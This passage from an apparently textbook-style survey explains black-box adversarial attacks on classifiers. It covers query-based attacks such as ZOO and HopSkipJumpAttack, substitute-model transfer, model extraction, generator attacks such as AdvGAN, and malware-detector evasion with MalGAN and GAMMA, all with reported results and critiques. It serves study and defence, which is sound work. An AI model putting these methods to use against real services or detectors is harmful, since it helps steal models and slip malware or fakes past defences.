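ZOO saves queries by estimating only 128 entries of the gradient at a time, changing those pixels, and then picking another 128. On large images it starts with a coarse perturbation of 32 × 32 pixels and enlarges it to fit the image, which cuts the number of values to search from 268,203 to 3,072. In difficult cases it later switches to a finer grid and concentrates on the regions that have changed most.

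On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the attack fooled the target on every image when any wrong label would do, and in at least 96.8% of attempts to produce a specific wrong label. With its better optimizer, its perturbations were on average at most 11% larger than those of the white-box attack. But it needed a very large number of queries. On ImageNet photographs, Chen, Zhang and colleagues allowed 1,500 rounds of 128 entries at two queries each, or 384,000 queries per image, and fooled Inception v3 on 88.9% of them. Making the network label a bagel as a grand piano, a deliberately hard case, took 15,227 rounds, or about 3.9 million queries.

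Later attacks need far fewer queries. Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, changes a randomly chosen square of pixels, queries the target, and keeps the change if the score moves in the attacker's favour. Each query tests many pixels at once. Gu and colleagues observed that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, which is probably why this works. According to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), which proposes a defence against score-based attacks, the strongest of these attacks can fool a model with only dozens of queries.

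### Following the boundary with labels alone

Finite differences are useless if the target returns only a label, since a tiny change to one pixel almost never alters it. Labels become informative only near the decision boundary, where a small step can change the answer. A decision-based attack therefore begins with an image that the target already mislabels and moves it closer to the original. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack, which works like this:

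1. Start from random noise that the target mislabels. For a targeted attack, start from any image with the desired label, such as a photograph of Alice.
2. Take a small step in a random direction that keeps the distance to the original image the same, and query the target.
3. If the label is still the desired wrong one, take a small step towards the original and query again.
4. Keep the new image if the label has survived, or go back to the previous image if it has not. Repeat.

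The attack adjusts its step sizes. A boundary is nearly flat up close, so about half the sideways steps should stay on the wrong-label side. If far fewer do, the steps are too long. The attack ends when it can hardly move towards the original without losing the wrong label.

On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack's median squared change per pixel was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ for DeepFool and 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for the Carlini-Wagner attack, both of which had full access to the gradient. Brendel and colleagues also used their attack on two commercial Clarifai models, which recognise brands and celebrities.

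The Boundary Attack throws away every step that fails, although a failed step is also evidence of where the boundary lies. HopSkipJumpAttack, from Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, uses the failures too. At a point x on the boundary, the attacker tries B random directions u₁ … u_B, each of length 1, and averages them:

gradient direction ≈ (1/B) · Σ φ(x + r·u_b) · u_b

Here r is a small distance, and φ is +1 if the target gives the wrong label and −1 if it doesn't. Directions that lead to the wrong label count positively and the others negatively, so the average points away from the correct label. The attacker takes a step in that direction, halving the step if the target no longer gives the wrong label. She then searches for the boundary along the straight line back to the original, halving the interval with each query, and makes a new estimate there. The first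 estimate uses 100 queries and later ones use more.

The table gives the median L2 size of the perturbation on ImageNet photographs after a fixed number of queries.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, any wrong label | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack, any wrong label | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| Boundary Attack, chosen label | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
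| HopSkipJumpAttack, chosen label | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

These images have 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, so an L2 norm of 9.75 means a typical change of about 6 levels out of 255 per value. A norm of 0.84 means about half a level, and the norm of 71.99 means about 47 levels, which anyone would notice.

NIST (2025) reports that recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. When the attacker sees only labels, the table supports that figure only for attacks that accept any wrong label, and even then the perturbation is more than ten times larger at 1,000 queries than at 20,000. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) estimates that decision-based attacks often need up to tens of thousands of queries. It adds that these queries are highly similar to one another, and some defences check for this similarity.

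Limiting the rate of queries does little to prevent an attack on a single photograph. In 2019, Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 requests a minute, according to Chen, Jordan and Wainwright. At that rate, 20,000 queries take about 11 minutes.

### Training a substitute model

All these attacks need new queries for each new image. An attacker can instead query the target only to train a substitute model, then run FGSM, PGD or any other white-box attack on the substitute as often as she likes. The spammer in the 2004 experiments used this approach with a naive Bayes filter. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, used it with neural networks on commercial services.

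Their attacker has no access to the target's training data and sees only labels. NIST's summary of the work refers to score-based queries, but Papernot and colleagues discarded the probabilities that Amazon's service returned and kept the most likely label. The attack builds its own training set:

1. Collect a small set of suitable inputs, such as ten images of each digit.
2. Choose a type of network that suits the task.
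3. Query the target for a label for every new input in the set.
4. Train the substitute on the labelled set.
5. For every input x in the set, add a new one, x + λ · sign(∇ₓFʸ(x)), where Fʸ is the substitute's output for the label y that the target gave to x. Return to step 3.

The formula in step 5 resembles FGSM, with a step size λ of 0.1, but it is used to choose informative queries. It moves each input in a direction in which the substitute's output changes quickly, and the target's output for the new input helps position the substitute's decision boundary. When Papernot and colleagues queried the target with random noise instead, the substitutes learned nothing useful.

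Each round doubles the training set, so 100 starting images lead to 800 queries after three rounds, 6,400 after six, and 102,400 after ten. To limit this growth, the attacker can switch after a few rounds to extending a random sample of 400 inputs, which reduces the ten-round total to 3,600.

Papernot and colleagues uploaded the MNIST digits to services run by MetaMind, Amazon and Google, which trained classifiers automatically and kept the parameters hidden. They trained a substitute model, starting from 150 MNIST images, and used it to produce FGSM examples at ε = 0.3. MetaMind's classifier mislabelled 84.24% of them. They repeated the attack starting from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. This substitute was only 67% accurate on ordinary digits, yet MetaMind's classifier mislabelled 78.72% of the examples it produced. The table shows the share of examples that Amazon's and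 Google's classifiers mislabelled, for two kinds of substitute.

| Queries | Amazon, neural network | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, neural network | Google, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000 (with sampling) | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

Logistic regression is a linear classifier, and Amazon's documentation indicated that its service used one too. This helps explain why such a simple substitute did so well there after 800 queries.

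These results show that hiding a model's parameters and scores does not protect it. They are weaker evidence about how hard a typical commercial model is to attack, because handwritten digits are an easy task, the researchers had supplied the training data themselves, and ε = 0.3 allows a large perturbation. At the same ε, between 64% and 69% of adversarial examples transferred to a locally trained traffic-sign classifier with 43 classes.

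Targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance, did much worse. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tried this method with 150 starting images and gave the substitute the same architecture as the target, which should have helped. The better of two attacks on the substitute succeeded in 26.7% of attempts on MNIST and 11.5% on CIFAR-10. ZOO, which queries the target during the attack, succeeded in 98.9% and 96.8%. The researchers did not run the substitute attack on Inception v3 because a large enough substitute would have needed an impractical amount of data.

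AdvGAN, an attack covered in the next section, can train its substitute together with a generator of perturbations, instead of training the substitute first and attacking it afterwards.

### When attacks transfer and when they fail

An attack transfers if the substitute's gradient points in roughly the same direction as the target's. The linear classifier of 3s and 7s from the previous section shows how close the match must be. Its weights were equal in size, and changing every pixel by ε in the correct direction lowered a score of 2 by 39.2ε. If the substitute gives the correct direction for only a fraction *a* of the pixels, the score falls by 39.2ε(2*a* − 1).

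At ε = 0.1, the substitute must be correct on more than 75% of the pixels for the attack to flip the label. At ε = 0.3, about 59% is enough, provided the pixel values can change by the full 0.3. This is why a transferred attack usually needs a larger ε than a white-box attack on the same model, and why a mediocre substitute may be good enough.

Papernot and colleagues looked for this agreement in real networks by comparing the signs of each substitute's gradients with the target's, pixel by pixel, on 10,000 digits. Unrelated signs should have given a test statistic of about 729. Pairs of random signs gave 596, and the substitutes gave between 61,403 and 88,813. The signs agreed most often in the centre of the image, where the digits are. But the attacks that transferred best came from the substitute with the lowest statistic, so the test shows that the gradients are related without predicting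 how well an attack will work.

Attacks generally transfer better when the substitute model is similar to the target. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) reports that success depends on this similarity, and that attacks also transfer better from substitutes whose loss changes smoothly. Papernot and colleagues concluded that the substitute's architecture has a limited effect, but their figures are mixed. After six rounds, at ε = 0.4, the share of examples that fooled the target ranged from 43% to 76% across nine substitute architectures. The best substitute had the same layout as the target, and the worst lacked the convolutional layers that image classifiers normally use to detect local patterns. NIST's taxonomy lists two further factors, the target's vulnerability and the substitute's complexity.

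An attack can also fit the substitute too closely. PGD will exploit any peculiarity of the substitute's boundary, including those that the target does not share. Gu and colleagues describe a family of remedies that apply a random transformation T to the image at each step:

maximise E[L(f_s(T(x + δ)), y)], subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here f_s is the substitute. One method resizes the image at random and pads it, which makes the attack slightly less effective on the substitute but considerably more effective on other models. Another shifts the image sideways, because different models rely on different regions of an image. An attacker can also compute one perturbation against several substitutes, so that it depends less on the peculiarities of any one of them. In the Carlini-Wagner attack, the attacker can raise the margin κ, since an example well past the substitute's boundary is more likely to be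 past the target's as well.

The simplest reason an attack built on a substitute model fails is that the substitute's decision boundary differs from the target's. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) illustrates this with a toy problem of three overlapping clusters of points. An attack that followed the substitute's gradient crossed the substitute's boundary but often stopped short of the target's, and it fooled the target in only 29 of 100 runs.

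Developers can also make a target resistant through adversarial training, which adds attacked images with their true labels to the training set. Papernot and colleagues trained MNIST networks on images attacked with FGSM, then attacked the networks directly and through a substitute model.

| ε in training | ε in the attack | Direct attack succeeds | Transferred attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
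| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

The transferred attack did better than the direct one against the network adversarially trained at ε = 0.15. The network's gradients had become misleading near the training images, but its decision boundary was still close by, and the substitute's gradients led to it. Defensive distillation failed for the same reason, because the substitute had normal gradients while the target's were almost zero. When the network was trained at ε = 0.3, the transferred attack nearly always failed at the same budget. All these attacks used a single FGSM step, so the low success rates do not show that the network would resist a stronger attack.

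Success rates from different papers are hard to compare. Papernot and colleagues measured the share of all their altered images that fooled the target, whereas Gu and colleagues define the fooling rate as the share of only those images that had already fooled the substitute. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) found no standard benchmark for transfer attacks and proposed one. Limiting queries gives no protection against an attacker who already has a suitable substitute because, as the paper stresses, the attack then needs no contact with the target at all.

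### Copying the whole model

A substitute model for transfer attacks only has to share some of the target's weaknesses, but in model extraction the attacker wants a copy that gives the same answers as the target on ordinary inputs, either to use it without paying or to prepare other attacks. Extraction resembles distillation, where a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. According to *CaBaGe* (2024), the main differences are that distillation usually assumes white-box access to the larger model and aims for a smaller or faster one, while extraction has only black-box access and aims to use few queries.

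The accuracy of a copied model depends heavily on the inputs the attacker sends to the original. In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) copied a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 95.5% accurate. When they queried it with images from CIFAR-100, which is drawn from the same collection of photographs, the copy reached 93.5%. It reached at most 66.6% with photographs of house numbers and 37.2% with MNIST digits.

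On an easier task, classifying house numbers, a copy trained on the model's responses to completely random inputs reached over 84% accuracy. Papernot and colleagues had failed with random noise on a digit task, but they used far fewer queries than is usual in extraction.

An attacker who has no suitable images can train a generator to make them. In data-free extraction, the generator G learns to produce images on which the copy S and the target model V disagree. The copy learns to agree with the target on those same images:

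min over S, max over G: E[L(V(G(z)), S(G(z)))]

This setup has the structure of a GAN, with the copy in the discriminator's place. The copy learns little from images on which it already agrees with the target model, so the generator is trained to produce images on which the two disagree. As the copy's errors are corrected, the generator has to produce different images to expose new ones. These images do not need to resemble anything real.

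The loss L is the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' raw scores, Σ|vᵢ − sᵢ|. Truong and colleagues recover the target's scores from its published probabilities. They avoid the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the usual measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, because its gradient shrinks towards zero as the copy improves, which stops the generator from learning.

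Training the copy requires only the target's answers. Training the generator is harder because the attacker needs to know how the target's output would change if the image changed. She estimates this with finite differences, much as in a score-based attack. Estimating a gradient for all of the generator's millions of parameters would take far too many queries, so she estimates it only for the image's 3,072 values. She uses a few random directions, which give a rough estimate that turned out to be sufficient. She then backpropagates this gradient through the generator, which she can do because she owns it.

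The copy of the house-number classifier reached 99% of the target's accuracy with 2 million queries. The CIFAR-10 copy reached 92% with 20 million queries, or 400 for every image in the CIFAR-10 training set, and was still worse than the copy made with CIFAR-100 images. At 1,800 requests a minute, 20 million queries would take almost eight days. The attack is therefore most attractive when the attacker cannot get data similar to the target's training data, or when the model runs on a device the attacker owns and queries are free.

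Later methods avoid estimating the target's gradient. *MisGUIDE* (2024) describes DisGUIDE, one such method, in which the attacker trains more than one copy and the generator looks for images on which the copies disagree. Because she owns every copy, she can compute the generator's gradients exactly and use her queries to train the copies. DisGUIDE also rewards the generator for images with varied labels. Another method, DFMS-HL, works when the target returns only labels. *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (2023) points out that DFMS-HL isn't strictly data-free, because it starts with a synthetic dataset of random shapes on coloured backgrounds.

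### Making the most of 100 calls

Few attackers can send millions of queries to an online service unnoticed. Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Networks for Black-Box API Attacks with Limited Training Data*, used a generator so that they would need very few queries. Their target was DatumBox, an online service that labels texts as subjective or objective and allows 1,000 free calls a day. They sent it tweets and trained a neural network on the labels it returned.

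With 3,000 labelled tweets for training, the copy disagreed with DatumBox on 25.8% of test tweets. With only 100, it disagreed on 45%, only slightly better than the 50% expected from random guessing between two labels. A conditional GAN, whose generator receives a label as well as random numbers, was then trained on the same 100 tweets. Its output was added to the copy's training set without further calls to DatumBox.

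| Real tweets | Synthetic examples added | Disagreement with DatumBox |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 45.0% |
| 100 | 50 | 31.2% |
| 100 | 100 | 27.4% |
| 100 | 150 | 29.0% |
| 100 | 200 | 28.4% |
| 100 | 300 | 31.8% |

The synthetic examples are lists of word counts, not readable tweets, and the generator also produces their labels, which may be wrong. Shi and colleagues think that wrong labels explain why adding larger numbers of these examples made the copy worse. With 500 test tweets, a difference of one or two percentage points could be chance, so the best number to add is uncertain. The improvement from 45% to around 30% is too large to be chance. Since the GAN added no new information about DatumBox, it probably helped by keeping the network from memorising its 100 examples. A simpler way of preventing memorisation might have worked too, but the experiment did not test one.

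The copy can also help an attacker find inputs that the target already gets wrong. Shi and colleagues propose running existing texts through the copy and selecting those close to its decision boundary, where the target is more likely to make a mistake. The attacker doesn't need to perturb the texts or query the target again, but will often select the wrong texts if the copy disagrees with the target on more than a quarter of texts.

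## How is a second model trained to produce attacks?

PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack solve a new optimisation problem for every image, and the work an attacker does on one photograph is no help with the next. She can instead do most of the work in advance by training a generator on many images. The generator, G, takes an image x and outputs a perturbation for it. The attacker adjusts its parameters, θ, to raise the target model's average loss:

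maximise over θ: E[L(x + G(x), y)], subject to ‖G(x)‖ ≤ ε

After training, the attacker runs a new image through G once and adds the output to the image. She computes no gradient and no longer needs access to the target.

For a given image and target, G cannot do better than a perfect search, because its output is one of the perturbations the search would have considered. It usually does slightly worse, since the same parameters must work for every image. However, G produces perturbations faster than a search does, and in several experiments they transferred better to other models.

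### Adversarial Transformation Networks

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained a separate network for each wrong label t that they wanted the target to give. Each network turns an image x into an altered image x′, and training minimises the sum of two squared distances:

β · ‖x′ − x‖₂² + ‖f(x′) − r(f(x), t)‖₂²

The first term keeps the altered image close to the original. In the second, f(x) is the list of probabilities that the target gives for the original, and r edits that list to make t the most likely label. It sets the probability of t to 1.5 times the highest value, leaves the others unchanged, and then rescales the list to add up to 1. Suppose the target gives a handwritten 3 the probabilities 0.80 for "3", 0.15 for "8" and 0.05 for "7", and the attacker wants "7". The edited list is 0.56 for "7", 0.37 for "3" and 0.07 for "8". Because the other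 labels stay in the same order, the network can reach this output with a smaller change to the image than it would need to push "7" to 100%.

The weight β balances the two terms. With one network design on MNIST, lowering β from 0.010 to 0.001 raised the success rate from 66.6% to 91.4%, but the digits became harder to recognise.

The attacks transferred poorly to other classifiers. A network that succeeded on 82.5% of digits against the classifier it was trained against succeeded on only 7.7% to 28.9% against four others. One of the four differed from the original only in its random starting parameters, yet the rate against it was 15.7%. When Baluja and Fischer trained a network against three classifiers at once, its success rates against the other two rose to 34.7% and 64.1%.

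They also trained networks to make Inception ResNet v2, an ImageNet classifier, output one of four target labels. One design added almost the same faint soccer ball to every picture, so it had in effect learned a universal perturbation. Others changed each image differently, for example by adding orange dots to a dog's face so that the classifier labeled it a volcano.

### AdvGAN: a generator, a discriminator and the target

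Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, added a discriminator to the training. Their attack, AdvGAN, uses three networks. The generator G takes an image x and outputs a perturbation G(x). The discriminator D receives both x and x + G(x) and learns to tell originals from altered images. The target f receives x + G(x), and its parameters stay fixed. The generator minimises a sum of three losses, while the discriminator maximises the middle one:

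L = L_adv + α · L_GAN + β · L_hinge

- L_adv = E[ℓ(x + G(x), t)] measures how far the target is from giving the attacker's chosen label t. In their experiments, Xiao and colleagues used the Carlini-Wagner function g for ℓ.
- L_GAN = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(x + G(x)))] is the GAN objective with altered images in place of images made from random numbers. It pushes the generator towards perturbations that leave the image looking like a real member of its original class.
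- L_hinge = E[max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c)] penalises a perturbation only for the amount by which its L2 norm exceeds a chosen bound c. A perturbation below the bound costs nothing, so the generator has no reason to shrink it further.

The constants α and β weight realism and size, respectively. To see what the terms contribute, Xiao and colleagues trained MNIST generators with different losses, allowing each to change a pixel by at most 0.3. With L_adv and a plain penalty on the perturbation's norm, 86.2% of attacks succeeded. Replacing the plain penalty with L_hinge raised this to 91.1%, and adding the discriminator raised it to 98.3%. The comparison doesn't show why the discriminator, which is meant to make the images realistic, also helped to fool the target.

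The evidence that the images look realistic is weaker. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw 100 pairs of ImageNet photographs, each an original and its AdvGAN version, and chose the more realistic one. They picked the AdvGAN version 49.4% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But the budget was 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255, and the study did not include PGD images, which people might have found just as hard to tell from the originals at that budget.

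Xiao and colleagues call this version of the attack "semi-whitebox". The attacker needs the target's parameters to train G, because the gradient of L_adv has to pass back through f, but afterward needs only G to produce attacks.

### Fixed and retrained substitutes

An attacker who can only query the target has no gradient to pass back, so she trains AdvGAN against a substitute model. Xiao and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. In static distillation, the attacker queries the target with ordinary images, trains the substitute to give the same outputs, and then leaves it unchanged while she trains the generator. In dynamic distillation, she alternates between the two:

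1. Hold the substitute fixed and train the generator and discriminator against it.
2. Query the target with the generator's latest altered images.
3. Retrain the substitute to match the target on both the ordinary and the altered images, then return to step 1.

| Target | Success with a fixed substitute | Success with a retrained substitute |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 30.7% | 93.4% |
| MNIST, model B | 66.6% | 90.1% |
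| MNIST, model C | 87.3% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 10.3% | 78.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-34 | 13.3% | 81.8% |

A fixed substitute matches the target only on images like those it was trained on. The generator changes images so that the substitute mislabels them, but the target still labels some of them correctly. Retraining the substitute corrects the errors that the generator is exploiting. On MNIST, the substitute had the same architecture as model C, which probably explains why attacks using the fixed substitute did well against that model.

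The dynamic attack still depends partly on transferability, although Xiao and colleagues say it does not. The generator follows the substitute's gradient, and the images it produces have to work on another model, the target. But the attacker queries the target during training to find out whether they do. If she used 10,000 images and retrained the substitute 50 times, she would send the target 500,000 altered images. She could then attack any number of new images without further queries, whereas ZOO needs new queries for each one.

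### The 92.76% on the MNIST challenge

The abstract of the AdvGAN paper reports first place in a public contest "with 92.76% accuracy". This figure is the attacked network's accuracy on the altered images, though it can be misread as the share of attacks that succeeded. In the contest, *mnist challenge* (2017), Mądry and colleagues invited researchers to attack a network they had trained to resist perturbations of up to 0.3 per pixel. They published the architecture and training code but kept the parameters secret. Each entrant submitted altered versions of the 10,000 MNIST test digits, and the organisers ranked the entries by the network's accuracy on them, lowest first.

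The defended network kept 92.76% accuracy against AdvGAN, mislabelling 724 of 10,000 digits, or 7.24%. The second-place entry, which ran PGD against three separately trained copies of the network, left it with 93.54% accuracy, so AdvGAN won by 78 digits. The low success rate fits the paper's other tests on MNIST networks with adversarial training, where AdvGAN's success rate ranged from 5.6% to 18.7%.

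Given the parameters of a similar defended network, which the organisers had made public, AdvGAN reduced that network's accuracy to 88.93%. Xiao and colleagues compare this with 93.66% for PGD, but after the organisers released the secret network, their own PGD attack with 50 random restarts reduced its accuracy to 89.62%. By 2021 the best entry had reduced it to 88.00%. Although these figures come from two different networks, they suggest that AdvGAN had little or no advantage over a thorough search.

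### When training pays for itself

Producing 1,000 adversarial examples took FGSM 0.06 seconds, an optimisation attack more than three hours, and AdvGAN less than 0.01 seconds, according to Xiao and colleagues. The last figure leaves out the time needed to train the generator. If training takes T seconds, a search takes s seconds per image and the trained generator takes g, the generator saves time only after

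N = T / (s − g) images.

We can take T from *NAT*, in which Nakka and Alahi (2025) trained each generator on 3.12% of ImageNet in 15 minutes. Training on all of ImageNet would take about eight hours if time grows in proportion to the data. The table also assumes that every PGD step takes as long as one FGSM calculation and that all the timings come from comparable computers.

| Alternative to a generator | Time per image | Images to recover 15 minutes | Images to recover 8 hours |
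|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation attack | 10.8 s | 84 | 2,700 |
| PGD, 100 steps and 50 restarts | 0.3 s | 3,000 | 96,000 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.0012 s | 760,000 | 24 million |
| FGSM | 0.00006 s | 18 million | 580 million |

These numbers are rough. The per-image times may come from small images, while the training times are for ImageNet photographs, on which a search would take longer. If so, training a generator would save time after fewer images than the table suggests. A targeted attack can raise that number, because Baluja and Fischer's method needs a generator for every wrong label. Covering all 1,000 ImageNet labels at 15 minutes each would take 250 hours.

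Someone who wants to get one photograph past a face login is therefore better off running a search. A generator suits an attacker who has thousands of images and would otherwise use a slow attack, or one who expects to lose access to the target. It might also suit a developer who needs millions of attacked images for adversarial training, but the target changes during that training, so an old generator may stop working. Baluja and Fischer suggest training a new one whenever this happens, which they consider practical because their generators took hours to train and the target took weeks.

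### Generators of universal perturbations

A generator can produce a perturbation without seeing the image it will alter. *NAG* (Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues, 2017) trains a generator that turns ten random numbers into a universal perturbation, and different numbers give different perturbations. The target model, with its parameters fixed, takes the place of a GAN's discriminator. The main loss is −log(1 − q), where q is the probability that the target gives to the label it originally predicted, once the perturbation has been added.

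With this loss alone, the generator might produce the same perturbation every time, so Mopuri and colleagues added a diversity loss. They apply two different perturbations to the same image, and the diversity loss falls as the target model's two outputs become more different.

The paper reports the fooling rate, the share of images whose label changed, at a budget of 10 on the 0-to-255 scale. On GoogLeNet, with access to its parameters, the new perturbations averaged 90.4%, compared with 78.9% for the earlier universal perturbations built from DeepFool-style steps. Both methods have results for 36 pairings of six networks, in which one network supplies the gradients and the same or another network is the target. The new perturbations average 66.9% over these pairings and the older ones 57.7%. The paper's own average of 65.68% is lower because it includes a seventh network that the older method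 was not tried on.

### Training for transfer

Naseer and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, trained generators on pictures unrelated to the target's task, such as paintings and comics. They also replaced the usual cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the scores for the altered image, with one that uses the difference between the scores for the altered and original images. The generator therefore has to lower the original label's score relative to where it started. For a generator trained on paintings against ResNet-152, the new loss raised the fooling rate on DenseNet-121 from 66.5% to 75.2%.

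The generator outperformed attacks that compute a separate perturbation for each image. At a perturbation budget of 16, with Inception v3 as the substitute, the best such attack in the comparison fooled three other undefended networks on 59.2% to 75.2% of images, while the generator trained on paintings fooled them on 98.9% to 99.8%. One likely reason is that a generator has to find patterns that work across thousands of images, so it is less likely than a per-image attack to overfit the substitute.

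According to the paper's abstract, perturbations learned on paintings, cartoons or medical images can fool ImageNet classifiers up to about 99% of the time. The substitute models used to get that figure were also ImageNet classifiers, so only the generator's training images came from outside ImageNet. Naseer and colleagues also tested an attacker who had no ImageNet model and instead used a network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays as the substitute. The table gives the fooling rates at a budget of 10.

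| Training pictures | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 47.1% | 31.5% | 29.0% |
| Comics | 48.5% | 33.7% | 31.8% |
| Chest X-rays | 40.8% | 22.0% | 20.5% |
| None (random noise) | 23.6% | 18.1% | 17.1% |

When the substitute and the generator were both trained on X-rays, the attack beat random noise by less than four percentage points on two of the three networks. With a perturbation budget of 32, the same generator fooled VGG-19 on 88.1% of images, but random noise of that size fooled it on 61.1%. An attacker therefore needs a substitute trained on a similar task much more than they need similar training pictures.

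Later generators mostly learn to change the values an image produces in a middle layer of the substitute, instead of its final scores. Nakka and Alahi found that one such generator, LTP, drew nearly the same circular texture on every image. In one example, it left about 83% of the layer's 512 channels largely undisturbed. Their method, NAT, trains a separate generator for each channel and keeps the 40 that transfer best. They trained the generators against one substitute, VGG-16, and tested them on 41 ImageNet models at a budget of 10.

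| Target models | Naseer and colleagues' method | Best earlier generator | NAT, one query | NAT, ten queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 convolutional networks | 60.9% | 71.5% | 84.0% | 93.9% |
| 7 transformers | 17.9% | 18.9% | 25.0% | 44.9% |
| 18 hybrid or efficient models | 34.2% | 35.4% | 53.6% | 74.1% |

The one-query column is the fair comparison, because with ten queries NAT gets ten different perturbations per image and needs only one to work. The rates against transformers are low partly because transformers process an image as a set of patches and differ greatly from the convolutional VGG-16. NAT also takes a long time to prepare. The first round trains 512 generators at 15 minutes each, which takes 128 hours, and the attacker then trains the best 40 on the full dataset.

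Transformers can still be vulnerable despite these low rates. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, LTP with a budget of 16 fooled a standard vision transformer on 53.5% of images and another transformer, Swin, on 94.1%. In Nakka and Alahi's tests, LTP fooled Swin on only 17.9%. The larger budget accounts for some of this gap, and the two studies may also have used different substitutes and versions of Swin.

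Attackers can use the same approach against synthetic-image detectors, which classify a picture as either a photograph or the output of an image generator. *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* (2026) presents Tricker, a reusable attack trained on pictures from one image generator and tested on pictures from another. "Amortized" means that the computation spent on training is spread over many later attacks. Tricker often worked on pictures from generators absent from its training, though one detector, D³, resisted the attack well on pictures from BigGAN. Against another detector, GramNet, the altered pictures had an average signal-to-noise ratio of 33.16 decibels when the training and test pictures came from the same generator, and 36.00 decibels when the training pictures came from a different generator, VQDM. The higher figure corresponds to roughly half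 the squared error, so the transferred attack changed the pictures less in this case.

### Malware: a feature list is not a program

An attacker can alter an image by changing its pixel values. Many malware detectors, however, classify a program by a list of features extracted from it, and changing that list does not change the program.

MalGAN, which Hu and Tan introduced in 2017, trains a generator to alter a malicious program's feature list so that a detector classifies the program as benign. Each feature is 1 if the program calls a particular system function and 0 if it does not. The generator takes the list and random numbers as input and changes some of the 0s to 1s. It never changes a 1 to a 0, since removing a function that the program needs could break it. The gradient for training the generator comes from a substitute detector, which is trained on the target detector's classifications.

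The result specifies which features a program should have, but someone still has to write a program that has them, runs, and does what the original did. Features also depend on one another, since added code can change a file's size and structure, which the detector may also measure. A success rate calculated on feature lists can therefore include attacks that nobody could carry out with a real file.

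GAMMA, a 2021 attack by Demetrio and colleagues, avoids this problem by altering the file itself. It adds material from legitimate programs without changing what the malicious program does, so every altered file still works. A genetic algorithm searches for the best additions. It tests a set of candidates on the detector, keeps the more successful ones, and combines and varies them to make the next set. The algorithm minimises the detector's score plus a penalty for the amount of added material.

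GAMMA does not train a generator and has to run a new search with new queries for each program. This makes it a discriminative attack, much like the 2004 spam attack that added innocent words to a message at the lowest total cost.

### How generators stay within a budget

The image attacks limit the size of the change in different ways. Baluja and Fischer's networks have only the penalty β, so nothing stops a single image from changing a great deal. Xiao and colleagues combine the L2 penalty with a fixed limit per pixel in their tests, 0.3 on MNIST and 8 out of 255 on CIFAR-10. In Mopuri and colleagues' generator, the last layer outputs numbers between −1 and 1, which they multiply by 10, so it cannot exceed the budget. Naseer and colleagues let the generator draw a whole picture without restriction and then bring every pixel back to within ε of the original:

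x′ = min(x + ε, max(G(x), x − ε))

These attacks use a generative model, but most of them add a perturbation within a stated budget to an existing image, as PGD does. A proof that no perturbation of size ε can change a model's prediction also covers a generator's perturbations of that size, because it does not depend on how the attacker found them.

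## How are realistic adversarial inputs made from scratch?

An attacker can create a new input instead of making small changes to an existing image. To make a car's vision system misread a stop sign, she can put stickers on the sign or manufacture a new one with different lettering and proportions that drivers still recognise. A proof of robustness to perturbations of size ε applies only to inputs within ε of an existing image, so it does not cover the new sign. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Shu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a broader class of attack that includes the new sign, and used a generator to produce the inputs.

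### Two definitions

Let f(x) be the label that the target model gives an image x, and o(x) its true label. Song and colleagues consider only images that look realistic to people, and define two sets of them:

- A *perturbation-based adversarial example* is an image x for which some test image x′ satisfies ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) = o(x′) = o(x) ≠ f(x).
- An *unrestricted adversarial example* is an image x with o(x) ≠ f(x).

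A perturbation-based example must lie within the budget of a test image that the target labels correctly, and it must have the same true label as that image. The target must also mislabel the example, so o(x) ≠ f(x). An unrestricted example only has to meet this last condition, so every perturbation-based example is also unrestricted. The reverse does not hold, because the new stop sign may be far from every photograph in the test set.

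The unrestricted definition also includes mistakes that no attacker caused. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that has learned to associate sharks with the sea and therefore mislabels photographs of sharks lying on sand. Other classifiers often mislabel the same photographs.

When researchers perturb a labelled photograph slightly, they can assume that its true label stays the same. An image made from scratch has no labelled original, so somebody has to look at it and decide what it shows.

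### Searching a generator's latent codes

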